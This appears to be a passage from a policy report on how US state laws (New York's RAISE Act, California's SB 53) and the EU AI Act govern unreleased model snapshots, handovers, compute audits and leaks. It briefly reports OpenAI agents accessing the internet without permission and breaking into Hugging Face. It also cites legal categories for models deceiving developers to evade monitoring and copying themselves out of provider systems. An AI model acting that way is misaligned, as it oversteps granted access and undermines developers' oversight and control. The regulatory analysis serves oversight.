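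Suppose a company has 10,000 H100 chips, which gives it 300,000 chip-days over a 30-day month. Declared projects account for 240,000 chip-days, and repairs and idle time for 45,000, leaving 15,000 unexplained. That is only 5% of the total, but Shavit estimates that GPT-3 would have taken about 3,640 chip-days at full efficiency, so the company could have hidden four runs of that size. An auditor would therefore need quite exact accounts to rule out even a fairly large run.

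An auditor who looks only at total computing use won't find small runs. A fine-tuning job on eight chips for two days takes 16 chip-days, or about 0.005% of the month's total. To find it, the auditor would have to examine individual jobs and ask why one of them opened a restricted snapshot without belonging to an approved project. For this kind of undeclared work, logs of who opened the weights would probably be more useful than any measure of computing.

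Unlike Shavit's scheme, internal accounts can cover every job instead of a sample, and they need no new chips. But the company controls them, which is a serious weakness if its executives want to hide a run from a regulator. The executives could record the run as routine testing, and the totals would still balance. This weakness matters little if the company is looking for one disobedient engineer.

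An outside auditor could make this riskier by checking a sample of the accounts. The auditor would pick chips and hours at random and ask for the code, data and output of whatever was running. If the company had mislabelled 1% of its chip-hours, 300 such checks would have the same 95% chance of hitting at least one, provided the auditor could recognise a false explanation. Someone who worked on the run would recognise it much more easily, which is one reason to protect staff who report undeclared work.

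## The New York and California laws on frontier models

At least three American states, including California and New York, have passed laws that apply to some AI models before release. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Neither requires developers to ask permission before passing an unfinished model to another company.

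New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Articles from before that date often describe provisions that no longer exist.

### Which models and companies

Both laws define a frontier model as a broad-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 such chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

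A frontier developer is a person or organisation that has trained or started to train such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still report critical incidents and publish a basic report when they deploy a model, but New York's main penalties don't apply to them.

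Many companies that receive a model in a handover have no duties under these laws. Firms that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the threshold covers early snapshots. If a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and shares a snapshot 60% of the way through, that snapshot has had only 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, so on a literal reading it is not yet a frontier model. The Act defines a "model weight" as a number in a frontier model, so the duty to protect unreleased weights might not cover the snapshot either. A reasonable counterargument is that a company becomes a frontier developer when it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which seems to assume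 that a model can be one while it is still in training.

### New York's duties before release

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

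The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers thieves and disloyal employees, and "external parties" may also include a partner that leaks its copy. But the Act sets no minimum standard, so a developer that describes and provides protection at a low level on RAND's scale could arguably comply.

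The law covers internal use more fully than most AI laws do. In its framework, the developer must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

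Under current state guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An assessment that a developer completes on 1 January might therefore not reach the state until 30 April. By comparison, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six or seven weeks after staff first saw agents using the internet without permission.

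Faster reporting applies to a "critical safety incident", which the New York State Legislature defined as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

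The last category excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

There are no reports of injuries from the Hugging Face break-in, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Under these definitions, the break-in would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

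The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no separate ban on lying about a model's origin, so a company that passed off another firm's model as its own would break this rule only if the lie also misled people about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The law therefore adds little to ordinary fraud and contract law for most undeclared models.

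### When someone buys the model

Under the bill that the New York State Legislature first considered in 2025, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, the recipient became the responsible "large developer" and took on the duties. The bill may still have covered transfers in December. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, universities would have lost their exemption if they transferred their rights to a commercial entity.

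The amended Act has no clause about buyers. Suppose developer A trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells all rights to it to company B, which has never trained a frontier model and runs this one unchanged. Under the 2025 clause, B would have taken over A's duties. Under the amended text, B is not a frontier developer because it has not trained the model. A is still a frontier developer, but its framework has to cover only its own frontier models, and A could argue that the model it sold is no longer one of them. The model might then not be covered by any framework. B could even fine-tune it without becoming responsible, if only B's own computing counts.

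A buyer that already trains frontier models, by contrast, must have a framework for its own frontier models, and these could naturally include one it has bought.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes hands or the information in the statement changes materially. The state therefore learns that a sale has taken place, but the Act requires the statement to include only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not the model sold or the buyer. The office can require more information and would be wise to ask for both. A developer could still license the weights to ten partners without filing anything new, because licensing doesn't change who owns the model.

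The penalty for failing to file, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue.

### How California differs

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds the two laws identical or nearly identical in many places, because Hochul's amendments brought New York's text close to California's.

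| Provision | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Published framework | Covers unreleased weights and internal use | The same subjects |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, to the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
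| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | The same |
| Incidents involving smaller models | No provision | Reporting encouraged but voluntary |
| Registration | Required, with renewal after a sale | None |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Protection for some employees |
| Territory | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No explicit limit to California |
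| Academic research | Exempt at accredited New York universities | No exemption |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the rules | The office can issue regulations | A state department recommends new definitions to the legislature |

New York's shorter deadline helps only if the event counts as a critical incident. Gluck describes the two states' definitions of that term as identical, but her summary of California's loss-of-control category mentions loss of property, and the New York text does not. Anyone relying on that point should check the statute.

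The greatest practical advantage of California's law may be its protection of whistleblowers. The law bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

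California's ban on retaliation protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester who learns that managers have hidden a snapshot from the review committee would probably qualify, but a data-centre engineer who notices the same snapshot running on a spare server might not. After a handover, the person who sees the problem may work for the recipient. The ban would not seem to bind a recipient that is not a frontier developer.

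New York's 2025 bill, as introduced, gave wider protection in one respect. It covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, and it barred a developer's contractors from retaliating against their own staff, which could have protected an employee of an outside testing firm. The amended Act lets any member of the public report a critical incident to the state, but it does not itself protect employees who do so. They would have to rely on general employment law.

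Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, sets similar requirements and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's 2025 bill originally required a yearly outside audit too, but the amended Act does not.

### Sending a snapshot to a partner

The Act does not require a large developer to publish a transparency report when it sends a snapshot of a frontier model to a partner that will help finish training it. Making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification or copying normally counts as deployment, and the developer must publish a report by the time it does so. But the Act excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", which covers joint development.

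The partner's work also falls outside the other main duties. It does not seem to be the developer's internal use, so the developer need not include it in the quarterly summaries. The duty to prevent unauthorised transfers does not apply, because the developer authorised this one. A sensible framework would include rules for partners, and the developer would then have to follow them, but the Act does not list handovers among the subjects a framework must cover.

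The phrase "primary purpose" could cause disputes. The partner might put the snapshot into a product with 10,000 customers while its engineers study the results. The developer could call this an evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if the customers relied on the product for ordinary work and did not know they were testing anything.

Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India took place years before either law, but it shows why the purpose of sharing a model matters. If OpenAI shared GPT-4 mainly so that Microsoft could build products with it, the handover would count as deployment, assuming the model was large enough. If OpenAI shared it mainly for evaluation, the handover would be exempt, and it would be unclear whether OpenAI deployed the model when Microsoft later showed it to Bing users. Microsoft had not trained the model, so it might have had no obligations for it.

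### A leak that injures nobody

Suppose the partner's employee posts the weights on a public website, as happened with Mistral's prototype. Thousands of people download them, but there are no known injuries. The developer does not have to report the leak, because a theft or leak of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

The 24-hour rule does not close this gap, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a literal reading, a leak that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, however dangerous the model. The developer would not have to report the leak until someone was injured, and by then nobody could recall the copies.

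The 2025 bill, as introduced, listed theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised access to weights as reportable incidents even if no one was injured. It also listed unauthorised use of a frontier model. That category would have suited the Mythos case better, since no weights are known to have leaked. A report was due only if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a leak of an old and fairly weak model might have gone unreported.

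The state could still penalise a large developer for a leak caused by a failure to follow its own framework. But the state would first have to find out about the leak, and a partner's loss of a memory stick may never become public. California's law is no better on this point, because its definition also requires an injury.

This seems to be the weakest part of both laws. A developer that knows it has lost the weights of a frontier model could report the loss in a few lines, and an early warning might give the state time to prepare before anyone gets hurt.

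### Training split between two developers

If developer A trains a model with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and hands it to developer B, which trains it with another 0.5 × 10²⁶, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The finished model passes the threshold, but it is less clear whether either developer counts as a frontier developer.

Read literally, the Act's threshold applies to the computing each person "has used, or intends to use". A used 0.6 × 10²⁶ and B used 0.5 × 10²⁶, so neither reaches the threshold, and nobody has to publish a transparency report or report an incident. The definition of a large frontier developer gives this reading some support, because it adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, while the Act has no similar rule for their computing.

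A regulator could reply that the definition of a frontier developer relies on the definition of a frontier model, which counts operations from the original training run as well as from later changes. B would then have to add A's operations to its own, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and would become a frontier developer.

Another argument is that A and B could count as a single developer if they planned the whole run together, because the Act's definition of a "person" includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". This argument is weaker if B bought the snapshot and A did not know what B would do with it.

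The regulator's reading fits the law's purpose better, because otherwise companies could avoid the law by dividing a run between them. Still, a judge might hesitate to penalize a company whose own computing never reached the stated limit. The published legal guidance allows both readings. Davis Wright Tremaine excludes companies that only use or build on another developer's model, but B does more than that. National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions and warns that fine-tuning and material modifications need closer assessment.

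Even if the Act covers B, it may not cover A's handover. If A never planned to go beyond 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and was not acting together with B, it had no frontier model when it sent the weights. The Act would apply to the model only after the handover, so A would have had no duty under it to tell B what safety training was missing.

Distillation is an easier way to stay below the threshold. The text Hochul signed in December 2025 counted some models trained on a frontier model's output as frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The amended Act has no such rule, so a customer could distil a hosted frontier model into a smaller one and remain outside the law.

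### What the state can learn about internal models

Both laws give a state some information about models that never reach the public, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found three kinds of gap. They cite an early version of New York's bill, which was still a bill in its amended form in January 2026. The provisions they describe, including the quarterly summaries and disclosure statements, match the amended text, so their analysis applies to the current law.

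The first gap concerns what the laws cover. Neither defines "extensively", so it is unclear how much internal use of a model triggers a review. The threshold could depend on how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on it. A developer might keep describing a model as research to avoid a review.

Models that keep changing pose another problem. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may have quite different abilities. The developer writes its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, and it can treat each small change as too minor to count. The next quarterly summary may mention the result, but the developer could have given a snapshot to a partner by then.

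The remaining gap is that regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent technical way to verify what a company writes. New York's register lists the companies covered but not the models they run internally, so the office could know nothing about a registered developer's strongest prototype.

A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would treat handovers differently. Kwon and Casper explain that the bill defines deployment as releasing a model or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Handing weights to a partner would seem to count, even for joint development. Officials could also request code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know about the developer. The bill's ban on deployment without complying would not affect a model that stays inside the company.

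To close the gaps, Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether a company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would still largely have to rely on what the company tells them. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, but could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Developers could also keep continuous records of changes and tests for inspectors to read. These would help with snapshots by showing when each one was made and what happened to it.

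### The case for narrow duties

There are good reasons not to regulate every early handover. New York requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in a transparency report. If a developer had to publish this report before giving evaluators a snapshot of the model, it would have to report on tests that had not happened yet. The exclusion for development and evaluation avoids that problem and makes it easier to involve outside testers early.

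Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly drawn rules could burden ordinary research and discourage useful experiments. A model can help engineers write code while it is still under development, so it is hard to separate use from development. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and detailed test results held by a government office could leak to competitors. The state would also need expert staff to interpret the results.

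Hochul wanted similar rules in the two states. She announced the law in *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a statement carried by EIN Presswire, and described it as creating "a unified benchmark among the country’s leading tech states". A developer that operates in both states can prepare one framework and use most of it in each. Extra duties in New York would have reduced that benefit, though the state still kept its own incident deadline and registration scheme.

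These arguments justify light rules for routine sharing with testers and development partners. They don't justify letting leaks of complete frontier weights go unreported. Such leaks should be rare, and reports of them need not contain trade secrets. The arguments also don't justify dropping the clause about buyers, which only established who had to do the existing paperwork.

### Enforcement and federal opposition

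From 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The Act's section on violations provides for civil penalties but not injunctions, although Gluck lists injunctions among the remedies. Other New York laws might still allow a court to stop a developer. The 2025 bill, as introduced, explicitly allowed injunctions and set much higher fines, up to 5% of the computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for each later one.

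In autumn 2026, New York opened a portal through which large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January. On 17 November, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help the state review companies' frameworks. The centre could give the state some expertise it would otherwise lack, although it will depend on the access developers grant it.

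Hochul is also considering additions to the law. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), one would require a way to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control. Such a mechanism could not reach weights on another company's machines unless that company cooperated.

The federal government may try to block these state laws. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In late November 2026, National Law Review was still advising companies to prepare for 1 January.

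Under the amended Act, the state office can let developers follow a federal standard for reporting critical incidents instead of New York's if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict, as long as they send the office copies of their reports. This applies only to incident reports, so the requirements for the framework and the quarterly summaries would remain.

New York can also fix some gaps without a new law, because the office may issue regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could define "extensively", ask sellers to name the model and the buyer, and state that a company continuing someone else's training run must count the operations already performed. It probably could not classify a leak that causes no injuries as a critical safety incident, because the injury requirement is in the Act itself, but it might be able to require a separate report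 of lost weights.

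## The European Union's AI Act

A model can come under the European Union's AI Act before its developer releases it to the public. Giving one customer in the EU access can be enough. The Act also covers some models that a company keeps for its own use, though lawyers disagree about how many.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. They put most duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it, wherever that company is based. The best guide to the rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules according to its own interpretation.

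### Large models and their snapshots

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can produce text, speech, or images or video from written instructions. A model that can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm to health, safety or society that could spread widely, and its provider has extra duties. This threshold is a tenth of the one in New York and California.

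The Commission expects developers to estimate, before the main pre-training run begins, how much computation they will need. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and cannot wait until training passes that threshold. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes this duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that planned to keep a model for internal use could argue that it had nothing to report.

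Under the guidelines, a developer also cannot treat every snapshot as a separate model. A model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, and anything the provider later does to it, or has others do, counts as work on the same model. Once the Act applies to a model, the provider has the same duties for a half-trained snapshot as for the finished model.

### When a handover counts as market entry

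A developer "places a model on the market" when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include hosted access and a copy on a customer's own machines. So a developer that sends half-trained weights to a bank in Frankfurt to use in its business has probably placed the model on the market, even if nobody else knows about it. Mistral supplied a prototype to an early customer in much this way, before these rules applied.

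A different term, "putting into service", includes supplying an AI system for the supplier's own use, as Kwon and Casper explain. A system is a model combined with whatever people need to use it, such as an interface and tools. The clause that sets the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing on the market, so it is less clear how the Act applies to a model inside a system that only the developer's staff use.

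Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model enters the market or goes into service. This should cover a developer that lets an outside laboratory test a snapshot, because the laboratory is examining the model and has no business use for it. The guidelines do not address that case directly.

Joint development is harder to classify. The guidelines count a first supply to another company on the EU market as market entry, and they contain no exception like New York's for access given mainly to develop a model. The developer could argue that the partner's work is itself development under Article 2(8). That argument is strong if the partner works on the developer's behalf, but much weaker if the partner pays for a snapshot to finish and sell as its own product.

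Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper give the example of models built to study safety problems, which would include test models with planted faults. A commercial prototype would not qualify just because researchers use it.

### The dispute over internal use

*Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a guide for companies by the law firm Weil, concludes that the Act generally does not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. The Act does apply if the model is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights. The guide bases this on the guidelines and on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act.

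Weil gives two examples. The Act covers a model that a financial company's staff use to produce investment recommendations, even though clients never use it themselves, because the service depends on the model and the model affects clients. If a company's model only helps employees draft internal reports and summarise their work, the Act does not cover it.

Kwon and Casper draw a broader conclusion from another part of the same recital, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff usually need tools and an interface to use a model effectively, so most models in regular internal use would be covered. Kwon and Casper also read the exemptions narrowly, arguing that the Article 2(8) exemption ends when internal use begins and that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models is not scientific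 research under Article 2(6).

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the question as open. It also examines other ways the Act might apply to internal systems, for example because the company using the system is in the EU or because someone uses the system's output there.

These readings are closer than they first appear. Weil accepts that the Act can cover a model that never leaves the company. And if building a model into an internal system always brought it under the Act, the exception for inessential internal use would exempt almost nothing. Whether the Act covers a model used only internally therefore depends largely on what "essential" means.

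Software development is a good test of whether an internal model is essential. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. If a company could no longer deliver its product on time without an internal model, a regulator could reasonably call that model essential. The company could answer that its engineers can still do the work by hand, though more slowly. A model that helps train a future model is further removed from any product that customers can buy today.

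Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, asks whether the Act applies to models like the internal prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. OpenAI would have a fairly good defence because it was testing the prototype when the break-in happened, and the test was not essential to any product. But a few staff also used the prototype, and the break-in could have affected people's rights if the agents reached personal data.

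OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the testing exemption for its long-horizon model, because staff were already using the model in their work. In both cases, someone would also have to show a sufficient connection with the EU.

### Who is responsible after a handover

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The guidelines apply this definition to several arrangements between two companies, A and B:

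| Arrangement | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| B builds a model for A, and A markets it | A |
| A supplies its model to B in the EU, and B builds a product on it | A, while B is responsible for the product |
| A supplies its model to B outside the EU, and B sells a product containing it in the EU | A, unless A clearly excluded use in the EU |
| Several organisations build a model for a consortium, which markets it | Usually the consortium's coordinator |

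The exclusion in the third row lets a developer pass on its responsibility by contract. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use explicitly. If B sells its product in the EU anyway, B becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document training it never saw, and A might have no duty under the Act to help.

It can also be unclear who has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes one that its owner hosts. The European Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If so, the owner would often be responsible.

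### The one-third rule

A recipient that modifies a model for its own purposes becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the threshold is 10²⁵.

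The limit is imprecise because the Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. An original model reported as taking 3 × 10²⁵ operations might have taken between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10²⁵, which puts the limit between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵. A recipient that used 0.9 × 10²⁵ could therefore be above or below the limit.

The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. A recipient that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the recipient must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report incidents.

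The amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Fine-tuning that undoes a model's safety training usually takes far less than a third of the original computing. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission assesses case by case whether a change is significant. It could therefore act against a small but dangerous modification, which a recipient relying only on the one-third threshold would not expect.

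### Unfinished runs and unknown sizes

The rule works best when the original is a finished model of known size. Suppose A plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations but hands the model to B after 1.8 × 10²⁵, and B adds 0.8 × 10²⁵ for its own purposes. B is a provider if the limit is a third of the operations A performed (0.6 × 10²⁵), but not if it is a third of the operations A planned (10²⁵).

The guidelines mostly refer to computing "used to train the model", which favours counting only the training that developer A did. One passage tells providers to count computing that "will contribute" to a model's capabilities, but it concerns a developer's estimate of its own training run. Counting training that A never did would also make little sense.

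If B simply completes the run as A planned it, the calculation has a neat result. Let *f* be the share of the run that A completed. B's computing divided by A's is then

(1 − *f*)/*f*,

and this is more than a third whenever *f* is below three quarters. A recipient that takes over at 60% does two thirds as much work as A did, so it becomes a provider. One that takes over at 80% does only a quarter as much and normally does not, even though the last fifth may include all of the model's safety training.

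B may not know how much computing A used to train the model. For many ordinary language models, B can estimate the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit for B would be 2.1 × 10²⁴. B can count the weights itself but depends on A for the number of tokens.

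If B can't be expected to know the figure and has no way to estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed limit:

| Original model | Limit when its computing is unknown |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Without systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

These limits can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For an original that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit falls from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For one that used 9 × 10²⁴, just below the presumption of systemic risk, it falls from 3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², or 90 times lower. B therefore has a good reason to make A disclose the original's operation count in the handover contract. To pick a row, B must also know whether the original posed systemic risk, which usually depends on the same missing count.

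A false account of a model's origin is a worse problem, because B would compare its work with the wrong original. Unless B can check the declared origin by technical means, it may be confident but mistaken about its duties.

The EU's rules handle a training run split between two developers better than New York's do. If developer A uses 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations and developer B adds 0.5 × 10²⁵, B has used more than a third of A's total and becomes a provider. The guidelines also require B to count the computing used to train the weights it started from. This brings B's total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the Act presumes systemic risk.

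But if A uses 0.9 × 10²⁵ and B adds 0.15 × 10²⁵, the total still exceeds the threshold, while B's part is only a sixth of A's. B would not normally be a provider, and A never passed the threshold itself, so neither clearly has the extra duties. The Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative if it learned the model existed.

### What the provider must tell the recipient

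Providers must prepare two sets of documents for their models, except for some openly released models without systemic risk. The first set, which the authorities can request, describes the model's design, training, testing, data, computing and energy use. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their own products, and the provider must supply it without being asked.

According to the European Commission, the second set must cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. The purpose is to let the recipient understand what the model can and cannot do. A provider that handed over a snapshot without mentioning that safety training had not begun would have trouble arguing that it had given the recipient that understanding. New York's law contains no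 comparable duty to the recipient.

However, the duty protects only companies that integrate a model into an AI system, which may not include a partner that only continues the training. It also arises only once the model is on the market, so a developer that considers the handover exempt research will not think it owes the partner anything. The documents are also still A's own account. A recipient that becomes a provider may simply add its changes to them, so B could pass on a false history in good faith.

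The provider must keep both sets up to date throughout the model's life. This should help a recipient that got an early snapshot, because the provider can't describe only the finished version. But the guidelines don't require separate test results for each snapshot.

### Binding duties and the voluntary Code

The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial testing, and assess and reduce its risks. The provider must also protect the model and the machines that hold it, and report serious incidents without undue delay. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents even if no one is injured, including the theft of weights and a model copying itself out of the provider's systems. A provider that lost the weights of such a model would therefore have to report the loss in the EU in circumstances where New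 York and California would not require a report.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they are meeting the Act's binding duties. A company that does not sign the Code must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments under the Code.

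| Source | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open models | Binding |
| Notification, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Binding |
| Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Voluntary |
| The Commission's guidelines, including the one-third rule | Anyone working out whether the Act applies | Not binding, but the Commission follows them |

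The Code asks signatories to assess risk throughout development, before a model is released. Kwon and Casper report that a change in the computing power used to train or run a model, or in what the model can access, can call for a new evaluation. Repeated assessment suits unfinished models better than a single test at launch. Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents throughout the model's life, even if they never release it. The Code also includes measures for the duty to secure the model's weights, which likewise applies before release.

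Signatories have considerable freedom in applying the Code. They define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. They must update their detailed report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools, but they judge whether a change is material. A company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and use lighter safeguards there, which would have been a mistake in OpenAI's case.

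### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise anyone during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

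According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), enforcement makes Brussels the world's top AI regulator. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This power could be valuable for governing unfinished models, but a developer might resist an inspection by arguing that its prototype is still exempt research. The power to withdraw a model from the market is of little use once a recipient has copied the weights.

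A separate reform, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, to December 2027 or later. It did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which describes the reform, also dates the Commission's guidelines to July 2026. This is probably an error rather than a reference to a revised version, because the guidelines themselves are dated 18 July 2025. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same one-third rule and fixed limits.

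In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how companies should divide responsibility for risk under the Code. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study offers a checklist for doing this. A company could use the checklist to decide who is responsible for a snapshot before a partner receives it, although the study is about responsibility within a single provider.

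As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any decision about an unreleased or modified model. This is only weak evidence that it has been inactive, because the Commission must keep companies' information confidential and prefers to begin with informal cooperation.

The Commission may also lack the information it needs to act. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the signatory places it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.
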